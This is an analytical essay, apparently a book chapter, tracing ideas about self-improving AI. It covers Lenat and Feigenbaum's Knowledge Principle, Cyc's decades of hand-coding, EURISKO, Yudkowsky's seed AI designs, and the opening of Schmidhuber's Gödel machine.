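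Expert systems were also brittle. Lenat and Feigenbaum imagine telling a skin-disease program about a ten-year-old car with reddish spots on its body, and getting a diagnosis of measles. Human experts have limits too, but their performance falls off more gradually. An engineer with an unfamiliar faulty circuit can fall back on general electronics, then on common knowledge about electrical devices (try turning it off and on), then on common knowledge about machines (try hitting it). Similarly, if someone drills a hole through the base plate of a milling machine, most people can see that the machine will still work for large parts but that small ones might fall through, whereas a factory scheduling program probably has no representation of the plate.

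The second premise, the Breadth Hypothesis, is that to cope with the unexpected, a system must be able to fall back on increasingly general knowledge and draw analogies with distant subjects. Lenat and Feigenbaum nevertheless think most of a system's power comes from specific knowledge.

Lenat and Feigenbaum expect analogy to work because similar causes operate in many places, so two things that share some unexplained features probably share others. Analogy would give new ideas to a program that has run out of them in one subject. They note that a million entries allow a trillion inferences that each combine two entries. Like Haase's program, such a system needs a way to pick out the few pairs worth considering. Lenat and Feigenbaum propose to "finesse it for now" by waiting until a program is finding good analogies through large searches, then asking people how they avoid such searches and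 adding that knowledge too.

McCarthy had written about expert systems' lack of common sense and agreed that it was a serious problem, but he doubted that adding knowledge would always fix it. Mycin, for example, had no representation of events happening in time or of the fact that bacteria are organisms. He asked whether someone could add these things as rules or would have to rewrite the program from scratch. He guessed that expert systems needed a new foundation, but that Mycin's rules could be moved to it more or less intact.

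McCarthy's other example was a horse at a birthday party. A system may have one record about horses and another about children's parties, with nothing connecting them. If someone suggests bringing a horse to the party to give rides, the system has to work out whether the horse is suitable for children of that age, whether the others should watch while each child takes a turn, and what to do about children who are afraid of it. He thought that answering such questions required logic, or something equivalent, to combine facts from both records.

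Cyc, the knowledge base that Lenat had started in 1984, then stored its contents in frames, which are records with slots much like EURISKO's units. The published paper's policy was to add new kinds of slot whenever something proved awkward to represent. But Lenat (1995), in *CYC*, lists things that frames still handled badly, including relations among three things ("Austin is between Dallas and San Antonio"), beliefs about other people's wishes, and statements about other statements. By the end of the 1980s the team had moved to a language based on formal logic. McCarthy was right that the foundation would have to change, and this counts against the idea that a system can grow just by accumulating entries. People made this change to Cyc, but a self-improving system that outgrew its representation would have to make such a change itself.

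### Explicit knowledge and control

Two more premises concern the form of knowledge. The Explicit Knowledge Principle is that a system should store much of its knowledge as separate objects, so that it can apply rules about rules to them. The Knowledge Is All There Is Hypothesis is that intelligence doesn't need a sophisticated, undiscovered control structure, because control strategies are also knowledge and a standard program can apply them. The system would choose a strategy, use it for a while, monitor how well it was working, and switch if another piece of knowledge gave it reason to.

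Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher and computer scientist, attacked the first of these in *The Owl and the Electric Encyclopedia* (1991). He complained that Lenat and Feigenbaum had skipped the conceptual work between broad intuitions about knowledge and detailed engineering. They hadn't said what makes a representation explicit, or how its meaning depends on context and use. For example, you can understand a note that reads "back at four" only if you know when and where its writer left it. Smith also argued that an intelligent system has to take part in the world it represents. Otherwise its entries, like an encyclopedia's, mean something only to the people who read them.

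Part of Lenat and Feigenbaum's reply to Smith concerned method. They thought intelligence was so poorly understood that the best way to study it was to build large programs and be surprised by them, without first settling the conceptual questions. For activities such as perception and movement, they answered that Cyc would hold descriptions detailed enough for it to understand people doing them.

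The Cyc team eventually conceded a good deal about context. Lenat's example is that you can usually see people's noses but not their hearts, which is false during heart surgery. The team therefore attached every assertion to one or more contexts, each with its own assumptions, and Cyc came to have about 10,000 named contexts. Smith could fairly answer that someone still has to spell out each context, which is the kind of explicitness he objected to.

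His point about taking part in the world is harder to answer, but it may matter less for self-improvement than for robotics. A program that runs an altered copy of its own code and observes the result is already taking part in the world it needs to learn about. EURISKO did this, while Cyc mostly just answered people's questions.

There are two separate arguments for the claim about control. One is that researchers in 1987 already understood deduction, induction, analogy and so on well enough that knowledge had become the bottleneck, which is a claim about the state of the field. The other is that methods of reasoning are themselves pieces of knowledge, which is closer to a choice of words. (Whether that choice makes the whole dispute disappear is a question for later.)

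Experience with Cyc later tested the first argument. Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, explain that Cyc's general theorem prover could in principle handle any question but was far too slow. The team looked in vain for a fast general method, which they came to regard as a trap. They instead wrote special-purpose reasoners, each with its own way of storing the relevant facts. One looks up chains of location, so Cyc can immediately infer that Austin is in the Milky Way. Another balances chemical equations. Cyc had 20 of these reasoners in 1989 and more than 1,100 by 2023. Lenat adds in a footnote that the team had quietly turned off the general prover about ten years earlier, because more than a million queries in a row had reached it as a last resort and timed out. The only effect was that Cyc sometimes ran slightly faster.

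This supports the Knowledge Principle fairly well, since the specific methods did all the inference and the general one did none. But it undermines the claim that control was a solved problem. The team needed three decades and an elaborate system of competing reasoners to make Cyc fast enough. When an application was too slow, they asked human experts how they avoided the cumbersome steps, then wrote another reasoner. Cyc's methods of inference were knowledge in the broad sense, but Cyc depended on people to find them.

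### Why learning would need knowledge too

The Knowledge Principle also applies to self-improvement, because learning is itself a task. A program that knows very little will therefore learn slowly. Lenat and Feigenbaum call this a Catch-22, because the programs that most need to learn are the worst at it.

They thought this "ultimately doomed" AM and EURISKO. Both programs probably had enough methods but started with too little knowledge, like a campfire too small and too far from the nearest trees to keep burning. Lenat had expected EURISKO to be limited by computer time, and had hoped it would be limited by the need to learn new representations. He concluded instead that a program like EURISKO needed a large fraction of "consensus reality", the things nearly everyone knows but rarely states, such as that water flows downhill.

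Wolfram (2023), discussing AM in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, says that generating true theorems mechanically is easy, and that the hard part is telling which ones mathematicians will find interesting. He thinks it is unclear how much their interest depends on abstract principles and how much on the social history of mathematics. To the extent that it depends on history, a program that knows nothing outside mathematics cannot work out which theorems will interest them.

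EURISKO's record fits this argument less well. Lenat never tested his diagnosis by giving the program a large store of everyday facts to see whether it would keep going, and he had already explained the same runs in two other ways. He thought a lack of common sense had been an advantage in the Traveller tournaments. When EURISKO damaged its own code, it lacked programming expertise and a self-model. Both are kinds of knowledge, so this failure doesn't contradict the Knowledge Principle, but a million everyday facts wouldn't have supplied them.

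In one of his notes on the draft, McCarthy asked, "What is the knowledge base about learning?" If learning is a task like chemistry, then by the Knowledge Principle a good learner needs specific knowledge about learning, such as which generalisations tend to hold up or when to abandon a line of enquiry. Lenat and Feigenbaum don't say in the published paper what this knowledge is. They do argue that everyday facts help, because people learn new things by relating them to things they already know. This argument is plausible, and probably a good one for learning from books, but it's much weaker for a program meant to improve its own search procedure.

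Children are another difficulty for this argument, because they seem to learn a great deal from almost nothing. Lenat and Feigenbaum answer that newborn brains are far from blank, since evolution has given them an architecture well suited to learning simple facts about the world, and senses that pick out edges, shapes and motion. This is surely true, but it supports the other side, because it means the right architecture can start learning without a large store of explicit facts. Turing hoped for more or less the same from his child machine. Lenat and Feigenbaum don't pursue the question further, considering it probably beyond twentieth-century science.

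### Three curves and a seed

Lenat and Feigenbaum sketch how fast a system could gain knowledge in three different ways, depending on how much it already has.

People hand-code entries at about the same rate whether the knowledge base is small or large. The rate might fall slightly as related entries become harder to find, or rise slightly as people copy and edit existing ones. Learning from language is hopeless at first, because a program that knows nothing can't tell that the pen in "the box is in the pen" is an enclosure and the pen in "the ink is in the pen" is for writing. Once the program knows enough to read, this becomes the fastest method. The rates for hand-coding and learning from language both fall to zero at the frontier of human knowledge, because nobody there can tell the program the next thing. Learning by discovery starts out slowest, but it speeds up as the system learns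 more and is the only one of the three methods that continues past the frontier.

Under the plan that follows from the curves, people would first hand-code a large "seed" knowledge base, the program would then read, and finally it would do its own research. The first two stages might each take about a decade.

Lenat and Feigenbaum's "seed" is a body of knowledge that grows mainly by adding more knowledge, so it differs from a seed AI. If control strategies count as knowledge, the system might improve those too, though the plan has no stage for it.

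How large must the seed be? That depends on how steeply learning speeds up. Suppose that people add *h* entries a year and that a program holding *K* entries adds *gK* a year by itself:

d*K*/d*t* = *h* + *gK*

The program starts adding knowledge faster than its typists when *K* reaches *h*/*g*, which, starting from nothing, takes (ln 2)/*g* years. That is about seven years if *g* is 0.1 and about 69 if *g* is 0.01. Whether the plan was reasonable or hopeless therefore depended on the value of *g*, which nobody knew. By Lenat and Feigenbaum's own account, every program so far, including EURISKO, was so far to the left on the graph that its learning curve was nearly horizontal. It is hard to tell from that part of the curve where the rise begins.

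It isn't obvious that *g* would stay constant either. If learning is a task like any other, it should have a competence threshold, beyond which more knowledge helps less and less. Yet their curve for discovery keeps rising. They admit that nobody can know whether the curve rises or falls beyond the frontier until a program has crossed it. That part of the curve matters most for self-improvement, because in 1987 nobody knew how to design a machine that improves itself indefinitely, so no one could have typed that knowledge in.

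For the size of the seed, they used estimates of how much a person knows:

- Cyc's planners multiplied 30,000 encyclopedia articles by 30 frames each, which gives 900,000.
- A Japanese dictionary project counted 200,000 words, with a frame for each in a few languages.
- Marvin Minsky of MIT guessed that people form four long-term memories an hour until adulthood. Over the 200,000 hours that Lenat and Feigenbaum allow for growing up, that makes 800,000.

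From these estimates they concluded that under a million frames would be enough to make a significant difference, and that building them would take about two person-centuries of work, $50 million and a decade. They estimated that a program might need only 20 to 50% of the concepts, reasoning that about 30% of them would give it a 30% chance of already holding any given analogy. The three estimates agree reasonably well about how much an adult knows, but they have no bearing on how much a program must know before it starts learning quickly.

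Lenat did not think success was likely. *Doug Lenat*, a profile subtitled "a twenty year bet", quotes him on why people should take a 2–10% chance of changing how the world works.

### What Cyc became

The Cyc team worked through encyclopedia articles and typed in mostly what the writers had assumed every reader knew. For example, if an article mentioned that a furnace consumes coke to turn ore into metal, the team would record that the coke and ore must be worth less than the metal, and then the general rule that products are worth more than their inputs.

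By 1995, after a person-century of effort, Cyc held about a million hand-written axioms using about 100,000 concepts. Lenat recalled expecting Cyc to start learning from text and through machine learning in the mid-1990s. It had not yet done so, but he wrote that the project was moving towards that transition and that he had very high hopes for the next ten years.

Ten years later, MIT Technology Review's *Cycorp* (2005) described a company of Lenat and 54 employees that sold services mainly to pay for work on the knowledge base. Customers got some use out of Cyc. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) reports that Cyc learned from an organisation chart that two people had once sat next to each other, inferred that they knew each other, and flagged a possible case of insider dealing. In a project with the Cleveland Clinic, Cyc looked for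 causal chains that might explain statistical links between mutations and diseases. One chain led in about ten steps from a mutation to early osteoporosis and also predicted slightly raised vitamin D levels, which researchers could check against patient records. Starting from a statistical link was much faster than asking Cyc to propose causal chains without one. As with Dendral, knowledge was most useful when data had already narrowed the question.

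But the company still prepared Cyc for each new business by interviewing experts and reading documents, as any builder of expert systems would.

By 2023 the knowledge base had taken 2,000 person-years of work, ten times the original estimate. Lenat and Marcus put its size at tens of millions of assertions, and Liu's critical history of the project, *Cyc*, gives 30 million assertions and a cost of $200 million. These figures allow a rough test of the prediction that learning would accelerate. Up to 1995 the project gained about 10,000 assertions per person-year. Between then and 2023 it gained about 29 million in 1,900 person-years, or about 15,000 per person-year. The rate rose by about half in 28 years, as the nearly flat hand-coding curve would suggest. If Cyc had begun to learn quickly by itself, the rate should have risen many times over.

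Lenat had some reason to warn against reading much into such counts. Cyc needed the fact that no moose is a mouse, for example, and similar facts about roughly a hundred million other pairs of living things. The team covered all of them by connecting Cyc to the Linnaean classification of species and adding a single rule. A knowledge base can therefore become more powerful while its size hardly changes. But the plan included a prediction that people would hand over the work of adding knowledge, and in 2023 they were still checking every axiom by hand before it entered Cyc.

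Cyc's software gave some help with adding knowledge. If someone entered that two horses don't share a leg, one tool would help them generalise this to the rule that two physical objects don't share physical parts. Another tool pointed out existing entries that seemed to contradict a new one. The plan depended on this feedback, in which existing knowledge made it easier to add more, but each round still needed a person. Cycorp also found that larger teams generally got less done in total.

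The threshold may be higher than Lenat thought, though that version of the claim is almost impossible to refute because someone can always ask for more knowledge. His original estimate of a million frames was more specific. It would correspond to about ten million assertions at Cyc's 1995 ratio of about ten axioms per concept. Cyc later passed that figure, perhaps three times over, but the takeoff did not come. Liu finds no evidence that Cyc has general intelligence and says Cycorp's secrecy made matters worse. In 1995 Lenat had asked "Is Cyc necessary?" and said the answer would be settled empirically. *A Community driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* returned to his question thirty years later and found that AI researchers still had no conclusive answer.

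None of this is strong evidence against the Knowledge Principle. Cyc did useful work where people had given it the relevant knowledge, as the principle predicts. The record counts mainly against the claim that a large store of everyday facts would lead to rapid learning, and against Lenat and Feigenbaum's view that learning could not be an effective way to build that store. Lenat and Marcus concede that the chatbots of 2023, which had learned automatically from text, were better at conversation than Cyc was after four decades of hand-coding.

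The plan got stuck at reading. In 1987 McCarthy had suspected that the main obstacle between people and such programs was the generality of ordinary words, not rigid grammar. To read a book can mean reading a particular copy or the work itself, and someone who wants a book to read on the plane may have neither in mind. By 2023 Lenat was looking to language models for help with this. His team gave GPT-3 a question to translate into Cyc's logical language, asking whether the listener had touched a blue object in the capital of France on a certain date. The result amazed them at first glance, but then they noticed that GPT-3 had written that the date touched the object. Lenat and Marcus still thought it might be easier for Cyc to start from such a garbled translation than to read English unaided.

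## Yudkowsky's seed AI designs and the skill of self-understanding

Lenat's seed was a store of facts that people would type in until the program could read for itself. The Cyc team had been entering facts for fourteen years when Yudkowsky announced a half-finished plan for a different kind of seed in September 1998. *Coding A Transhuman AI* (Yudkowsky, 1998) was about designing an AI that improves itself. The sections he had written by then covered self-enhancement, modules for particular domains, a world-model to join them, and "representing, noticing, understanding, and inventing", but none was about giving the program everyday facts.

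He published a second version in 2000 and *General Intelligence and Seed AI* in 2001. His fullest account, *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, dates from 2002 and appeared in print in 2007.

### The architectural bottleneck

Yudkowsky's first design came out of an argument with the philosopher Max More, who was sure that people would build human-level AI but doubted that it would quickly become vastly superhuman. Yudkowsky tried to list the properties of a self-improving AI that would settle the question, and decided that the list needed its own page.

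His direct reply to More, *Singularity Analysis* (Yudkowsky, 1998), describes the AI's progress in terms of power, efficiency and intelligence. Power is the available computing power, which is more or less fixed in the short run. Efficiency is how much intelligence the program gets out of a given amount of power. A more intelligent program can optimise its own code better, which makes it more efficient and therefore more intelligent again. As with k in the reactor, the process sustains itself only if each gain leads to another at least as large.

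Yudkowsky guessed that the AI would stall at understanding its own architecture, somewhere short of human ability, and would quickly pass the human level once it understood it. His reason was that a program that doesn't understand architecture "can only optimize optimizers", whereas one that does can write itself new abilities. He cited EURISKO as a precedent, writing that its great lack was the ability to program new domains. This fits the record, since Lenat had to type in the Traveller units himself and EURISKO never managed to rewrite its control loop. But it only shows that there is an obstacle at that point. Yudkowsky also claimed that there are no more obstacles after it, which he called "just a guess".

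He also gave More's side a better argument than More had, which was that all humans have roughly the same intelligence, so perhaps every intelligent system stops improving at about that level. He answered that people don't wire their own brains. A much simpler process, directed by genes, does, so the human level might show where that process stops improving intelligence but not where a human-level programmer would.

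In *The Plan to Singularity* (1999), Yudkowsky rejected building AI from "a few simple principles and a lot of knowledge" or from a few simple principles and a lot of hardware. He thought a seed AI would need more original architectural design than any single project could produce. He planned to release the core architecture as open-source software and let an industry supply the content, much as the web had grown on a few shared protocols. He wanted to finish by 2010, preferably by 2005. After he helped found the Singularity Institute in July 2000, he decided that a private research team might be enough.

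### Domdules

"Domdule" is Yudkowsky's contraction of "domain module", a part of the AI specialised for one domain. He credited the idea to David Marr, who had explained human vision as a series of steps that extract higher and higher features, from a flat array of light to a model of solid objects. Marr called the middle step the 2½-D sketch. Yudkowsky wrote in 1999 that a seed AI needed "2.5D code" rather than 2.5D vision. He also didn't plan to give it a simulated room to explore, because he thought code was already a richer environment than any such room.

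Emlyn O'Regan, a correspondent of Yudkowsky's, objected that optimising your code to make you better at optimising your code sounded circular and empty. Yudkowsky replied that the optimising would be divided among modules. One would analyse causes, another combine design elements, and another hold a pool of heuristics. The domdule for code would contribute what is specific to code, and other domdules would contribute analogies. Because each module would handle its own subproblems, the AI could identify which one was performing badly and work on that. He pointed out that EURISKO could apply "examine nearby cases" to "investigate extreme cases" and get "investigate cases close to extremes", which is specific enough to be useful.

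I think this resolves the circularity, but it doesn't show that the gains would continue, because a program can run out of improvements to ten modules just as it can to one.

Yudkowsky thought the AI didn't need to learn other subjects, but that they would help it as sources of analogy, just as programmers learn languages they will never use. Lenat and Feigenbaum thought a program would run out of ideas without knowledge of other subjects, but neither side had experimental evidence.

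Another correspondent, Billy Brown, suggested a safer kind of AI, which would write and modify other programs but have no module for thinking about thought and no way to recode itself while running. Yudkowsky (1998) doubted that anyone could remove an AI's self-perception and leave the rest working. If one domdule can reason about a second and the second can reason about the first, the system is already reasoning about itself. He wrote that EURISKO "would collapse in a heap" without its ability to watch itself. This is probably true, because EURISKO chose its heuristics by their past results. But tracking those results takes far less self-knowledge than understanding an architecture, and Brown's AI might have needed only that kind of tracking.

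### A sense for code

Human programmers read code line by line. Someone reading a tic-tac-toe program recognises a condition here and a search there, and gradually infers that the whole program plays the game. Unless the program is very small, the reader soon loses track of the code itself and relies on memories of what each part is supposed to do. Yudkowsky compared programmers to blind painters who paint a picture one pixel at a time. He proposed giving the AI the sense that programmers lack, which he called a codic cortex and later a codic modality.

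In *What is a codic cortex?* (2000), Yudkowsky explained that the codic cortex would see code and other parts of the AI would write it. People see the edge of a knife as a contrast before they think about what a sharp edge is for. In the same way, the codic cortex might register that a line of code follows a pointer (an address in memory) without checking that the pointer points to anything, or that every pointer reaching that line refers to the same class of object. It would build larger features, such as modularity, from many of these small ones, and the rest of the AI would form concepts about them.

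EURISKO could have used this kind of information when it replaced EQUAL with EQ in its own code. A sense that detected whether the two objects compared on a line were always the same object in memory would have shown which replacements were safe.

Yudkowsky suggested building such a sense by running each line on perhaps a hundred typical or special inputs and a thousand random ones, and using the results as a blurred image of what the line does. This would show common behaviour well but could miss rare behaviour. If a replacement causes an error on one input in 10,000, a thousand random inputs will miss it about 90% of the time. The AI would then have to find the error by choosing good special cases or by reasoning about the code. He said many other methods were possible, but he never specified the modality in detail.

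The codic modality is hard to classify as either general reasoning skill or domain knowledge. It is as specific to programming as any expert's rules, but it is part of the AI's architecture because it is machinery for perceiving code.

The Foresight Institute's *Singularity and the codic cortex* argues that a special organ that makes programming much easier than everything else is unlikely. Computers are much faster than people at the bookkeeping in programming, but the hard part is inventing new concepts and understanding whatever the program is about, which takes the whole mind. An AI that rewrote itself would also have to outdo a large group of very clever people, each of whom has spent a career on one of the thousands of techniques that go into an AI.

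Some of this objection doesn't apply to Yudkowsky, because he agreed that a sense is useless without a mind to use it. But he also thought that an AI with a codic modality might out-program people before it matched their general intelligence, and the objection counts against that claim. Better perception would help with EQ and EQUAL, where the relevant facts are all in the code, but would help much less with thinking of a better way to learn.

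### Layers and milestones

Yudkowsky said the second *Coding a Transhuman AI* was meant to divide intelligence into functions, so that programmers would know what they were doing as they wrote each line. He described intelligence in layers, with thoughts built from concepts, concepts resting on sensory modalities, and modalities resting on code. When someone hears "green hotdog", for example, the concept "hotdog" calls up a picture and "green" changes its colour. He complained that in older AI programs, the symbol for a hotdog was a Lisp token with no concept behind it, so there was nothing for "green" to change. He left open which layers programmers would write and which the AI would learn.

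Jim Fehlinger, who had read this version closely, found the model too static. He also warned Yudkowsky that wanting a "rocket fuel" for the Singularity might distort his judgement about how minds work. Yudkowsky answered that he tried not to get attached to any particular theory, and that he mainly disagreed with people who expected one major trick to explain intelligence. He thought intelligence took "lots and lots of major tricks", and that nobody could be sure of having found them all.

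*Milestones for GISAI* (Yudkowsky, 2001), whose title abbreviates *General Intelligence and Seed AI*, lists the development steps in order. The programmers first get each part running alone, then get all the parts to produce a single preplanned thought. Next they write some concepts by hand, such as "three billiard balls". Later they delete that concept and put the AI in a simple world where it would be useful, to see whether the AI forms it again. Yudkowsky expected that the general concept of number would be extremely difficult for the AI to form.

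Yudkowsky wanted a concept of number that the AI could use to perceive three balls, recall an example and apply the idea elsewhere. AM's row of Ts would hardly count as a number by that standard.

The milestones fall into three stages:

- The programmers work towards general intelligence, while heuristics improve other heuristics in the background, as in EURISKO.
- The AI begins to use its general intelligence to understand and change its own design, and rewrites itself in machine code.
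- People teach it whatever they know or it asks for, especially about design, until its skills reach the human level.

Lenat and Feigenbaum had planned to put in the knowledge first and have the system learn and discover things afterwards. Yudkowsky left most of the teaching until last, and expected that stage to go fastest because people could by then explain things to the AI in general terms instead of programming them.

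### Talents, expertise and competence

The 2002 paper says most clearly where knowledge fits. Yudkowsky describes intelligence as a "supersystem" of interdependent parts, each specialised for an internal job. A heart isn't an organ for chasing prey, though nobody can chase prey without one. Similarly, a part of the mind that forms memories or directs attention contributes to many abilities without being the organ for any of them. The scheme has two steps:

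computational subsystems → cognitive talents

cognitive talents + acquired expertise → competence in a domain

Both steps are many-to-many, so one subsystem can support several talents and one talent can support competence in several domains. An AI could then use its competence to improve each of the things that produced it. It could add expertise through ordinary learning, improve its talents by bringing deliberate reasoning into processes that are automatic in people, such as forming categories, and improve its subsystems by rewriting its code. Yudkowsky thought each of these required more advanced intelligence than the one before.

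Programming is therefore a special domain, since competence in it can improve all three. An AI with excellent talents but no programming expertise would be unable to start, so it needs domain knowledge. In *Essentials of general intelligence*, a chapter written for the same book, Peter Voss (2002) gave domain knowledge a similar role. He defined general intelligence as the domain-independent skills needed to acquire domain-specific knowledge. Yudkowsky took from Voss the idea that a mind's abilities form a surface with hills and spikes, and that a spike in learning or self-improvement tends to raise the rest. Yudkowsky compared such abilities to the central squares in chess.

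The same scheme explains why he rejected expert systems. Their builders wrote competence in one domain directly into the program, without the talents that let a person acquire it. He thought this habit had led researchers to expect one subsystem per ability, and to ask what domain an intelligent AI would be intelligent in. He believed that combining such systems would never produce general intelligence, and he suspected that specialised AI couldn't achieve humanlike performance even in most single domains. He made an exception for the senses, where specialised work was making real progress.

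That suspicion is hard to test. Dendral did expert work in chemistry, and IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess. Yudkowsky says that Deep Blue plays very differently from a person and that its method doesn't carry over to anything else. This is a reasonable account of generality, but it means that almost no success by a specialised program could count as evidence against his view.

### When a program can say "I"

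Yudkowsky's 2002 paper also uses an imaginary AI called Aisa to explain what a program needs to have a self-model. A token spelled "Aisa" doesn't give the program knowledge of itself, just as a token spelled "hamburger" doesn't give it knowledge of hamburgers. But if Aisa can detect when it uses a certain heuristic, and notices what tends to follow, it can predict its own behaviour. If it finds that giving some process more computing time produces useful thoughts in certain situations, and starts doing so in those situations, it is using the model to control itself.

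Aisa might model a similar AI, Aileen, as accurately as it models itself. But Aisa predicts what Aileen will do, while it decides what it will do itself. A plan with three steps makes sense only if Aisa expects to carry out the second and third, and that depends on its own later decisions. Yudkowsky thought an AI whose reasoning reflected this difference could legitimately say "I". He recalled Lenat remarking that Cyc knew there was a thing called Cyc, and that this thing was a computer, but didn't know that it *was* Cyc.

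By this test, EURISKO had a fair self-model of its heuristics but almost none of its Lisp code, where it did the most damage.

### Starting from an intelligent core

Yudkowsky warned against relying on a seed AI to start with hardly any intelligence and work its way up. Self-improvement uses whatever intelligence the system already has, so a weak system can make only weak improvements, and recursive self-improvement is "not a cheap way to achieve AI". The core could be primitive, but it had to be a mind with all the necessary parts, and he didn't expect it to be simple.

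The core most needs the ability to follow how small parts serve larger purposes, which Yudkowsky calls holonic understanding. Someone designing a bicycle has to get from "good transport" to "fast propulsion", then to a wheel, then to spokes and tyres. An AI improving itself similarly has to connect "think better" with particular lines of code. A young AI could do this only for small pieces, and only where the programmers had supplied a clear measure of success.

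He divided the AI's development into epochs, with separate tracks for its understanding of code, its self-improvement and its share of the work:

| Epoch | Understanding of code | Self-improvement | Share of the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rewrites code without changing the algorithm | Applies fixed routines until they run out | No more help than an ordinary optimising compiler |
| 2 | Changes algorithms using simple beliefs about what the code is for | Searches for improvements, but needs exponentially more computing for linear gains | Improves a few components, without noticeably speeding up the project |
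| 3 | Connects simple measures of usefulness to algorithms, so it could invent and test new ones | Usually has many improvements in view, but only the programmers open up new kinds | Does a significant part of the work, while the programmers supply nearly all the creativity |
| 4 | Connects the idea of intelligence to its own thinking and code, so it could add a new process | Sometimes becomes clever enough to see new kinds of improvement | Makes the same kinds of improvement as the programmers, who are better at it or have more time |

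Another track covers overall intelligence. It starts with tools that do what programmers specify, moves on to "prehuman" AI, which has some mindlike behaviour, and ends with "infrahuman" AI, which thinks in broadly the way people do but much less well.

The optimiser that runs on its own source code is in epoch 1 on every track. EURISKO is harder to place because it could change code to suit a purpose when Lenat had recorded the purpose in a slot, which resembles epoch 2. But Yudkowsky wrote in 2002 that working out such purposes unaided was still beyond any AI, and EURISKO's results with ordinary Lisp support his claim.

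The tracks stop just before the AI equals its programmers. Yudkowsky pointed out the gap himself and said the field considered the obvious next epochs taboo. In those epochs, the AI would match its programmers, then overtake them, and eventually keep improving without them.

### Weak and strong self-improvement

To explain why those later epochs might differ, Yudkowsky separates an improver from the content it works on. In weak self-improvement, the improver stays the same while the content grows, and existing content makes it easier to add more. Human culture is his main example, because people have accumulated knowledge at an increasing rate with essentially the same brains. Lenat's learning curves mostly describe this kind of growth. In strong self-improvement, the content also improves the improver, as when an AI uses what it has learned about programming to write a better version of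 itself.

A toy model, made up for illustration and not taken from Yudkowsky's papers, shows how much this can matter. Let *K* be the content and *c* the fixed ability of the improver. Weak self-improvement is then

d*K*/d*t* = *cK*

which gives exponential growth. For strong self-improvement, let the improver's ability grow with the content, as *cK*ᵃ with *a* above 0:

d*K*/d*t* = *cK*¹⁺ᵃ

With *a* = 1 and *c* = 1, the solution for the strong process is *K* = *K*₀/(1 − *K*₀*t*), where *K*₀ is the starting content. Starting from *K* = 1, the strong process diverges at *t* = 1, when the weak process has only reached 2.7. Starting from *K* = 0.01, the strong process takes 99 units of time to reach 1 and diverges at *t* = 100, while the weak process reaches 1 in 4.6 units. The strong process is slower when *K* is small because it has a poor improver as well as little content.

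This matches Yudkowsky's warning about unintelligent cores. He argued that although culture grows exponentially, a seed AI could grow more slowly than that early on and faster later. Programmers can greatly shorten the slow part. If they add 0.01 per unit of time to the system that starts at 0.01, so that d*K*/d*t* = 0.01 + *K*², it diverges at about *t* = 14.7 instead of 100. They contribute more than the AI until about *t* = 6.9, much as in his programmer-dominated epochs.

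Diminishing returns remove the divergence. If improvements become harder to find in proportion to *K*, the rate falls from *K*² to *K* and growth is only exponential. If the difficulty grows as *K*¹·⁵, the rate is √*K*, and a system that starts at 1 reaches only 36 by *t* = 10, while the weak process has passed 22,000. So a process can be strongly self-improving in Yudkowsky's sense and still grow slowly. Diminishing returns also stop Yampolskiy's self-applied optimiser. Yudkowsky hoped that an AI that understood its design could find better algorithms as well as tune the old ones, but nobody had measured how quickly better algorithms would become harder to find.

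The line between weak and strong self-improvement is also less clear than the equations suggest. Ben Goertzel, who co-edited the book for which Yudkowsky wrote his paper, described a mind like the human brain, whose low-level learning mechanisms are fixed but which can learn better high-level ways of learning. Yudkowsky classed this as weak. But people who learn statistics become better at finding things out, so the content they learn improves their ability to learn more, even though the low-level mechanisms stay the same. The Foresight Institute article makes a similar point about programmers, who can now do in a few lines what once took a box of punched cards. It objects that nobody has explained why learning new ideas should be less effective than rearranging the substrate. A fixed brain presumably does limit how much better ideas can help, but the distinction between weak and strong doesn't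 show how close that limit is.

### General intelligence as an assumption

Nobody ever tested these designs by building one. When O'Regan asked in 1999 whether work on the AI had begun, Yudkowsky said he was designing a new programming language because existing software and hardware were inadequate. Three years later he planned to start as soon as the Singularity Institute found the money, and he admitted that his paper described the parts of intelligence without explaining how to build them. LessWrong's entry on seed AI, last edited in 2021, still reports that none exist. Yudkowsky therefore had no program whose results could surprise him and prove him wrong, as EURISKO's could for Lenat.

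The larger difficulty is that the seed AI part of Yudkowsky's 2002 paper assumes someone has already built a general intelligence. Given that assumption, he has a good argument that self-improvement can begin. People can learn to program and to improve an AI, so an AI with the same general ability should be able to learn it too, and he calls the opposite view "biological chauvinism". But this argument only shows that the AI could match its programmers' ability. Hall points out that a mind able to build its equal may not be able to improve without limit, because human intelligence might fall just short of what that takes.

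The assumption also settles most of the question of what a system needs at the start. An AI with general intelligence can presumably acquire expertise in programming, so a lack of expertise no longer looks like the main obstacle. Yudkowsky thought general intelligence was the best thing to aim for, but he conceded that self-improvement might in theory begin without it, since evolution had produced intelligent minds without being intelligent itself.

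## Designs that begin with a small general core

Yudkowsky expected even a primitive seed AI to need many specially designed parts. Other researchers hoped to begin with only a general method for proving or learning things and enough knowledge to get it going. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, took this idea furthest. He described the Gödel machine, a program that can rewrite any part of itself, including the part that decides on rewrites, but only after it has proved that the rewrite is worth making. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) treats the Gödel machine as the strictest mathematical version of recursive self-improvement.

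### How the Gödel machine works

A Gödel machine starts with two programs that share its computing time. The initial solver deals with the outside world and can be any ordinary learning algorithm, even a poor one. Schmidhuber lists Lenat's self-modifying program among the candidates. The proof searcher looks for a piece of replacement code together with a proof that the machine would do better by switching to it.

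Proofs have to start somewhere, so the builder supplies axioms, which the machine takes to be true:

- Hardware axioms state how each instruction changes the contents of memory from one step to the next.
- Cost and reward axioms state what each instruction or outward action costs, and which inputs count as reward or punishment.
- Environment axioms limit how the outside world may respond to what the machine does.
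- Initial-state axioms give the machine's own starting program, bit by bit.
- Utility axioms state the overall goal, such as the most reward expected over the rest of the machine's life.

The builder also includes the usual axioms of arithmetic and probability. The program can contain a full description of itself without circularity, because a program can include a routine that prints the whole program.

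Listing proofs in order of length would take time that grows exponentially with the length of the proof. The searcher instead tries programs that write proofs, since a short program can sometimes write a long proof. These programs can add an axiom to the current proof or apply a rule of inference to two earlier lines, but they have no instruction for adding an unsupported line. They can also copy part of the machine's current memory into the proof as an observed fact, with a time attached. Because that memory includes inputs from the world, the machine can reason from its experience.

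A checking instruction then tests whether the last line of the proof has a particular form, which Schmidhuber calls the target theorem:

*u*(switch at time *t*) > *u*(do not switch at time *t*)

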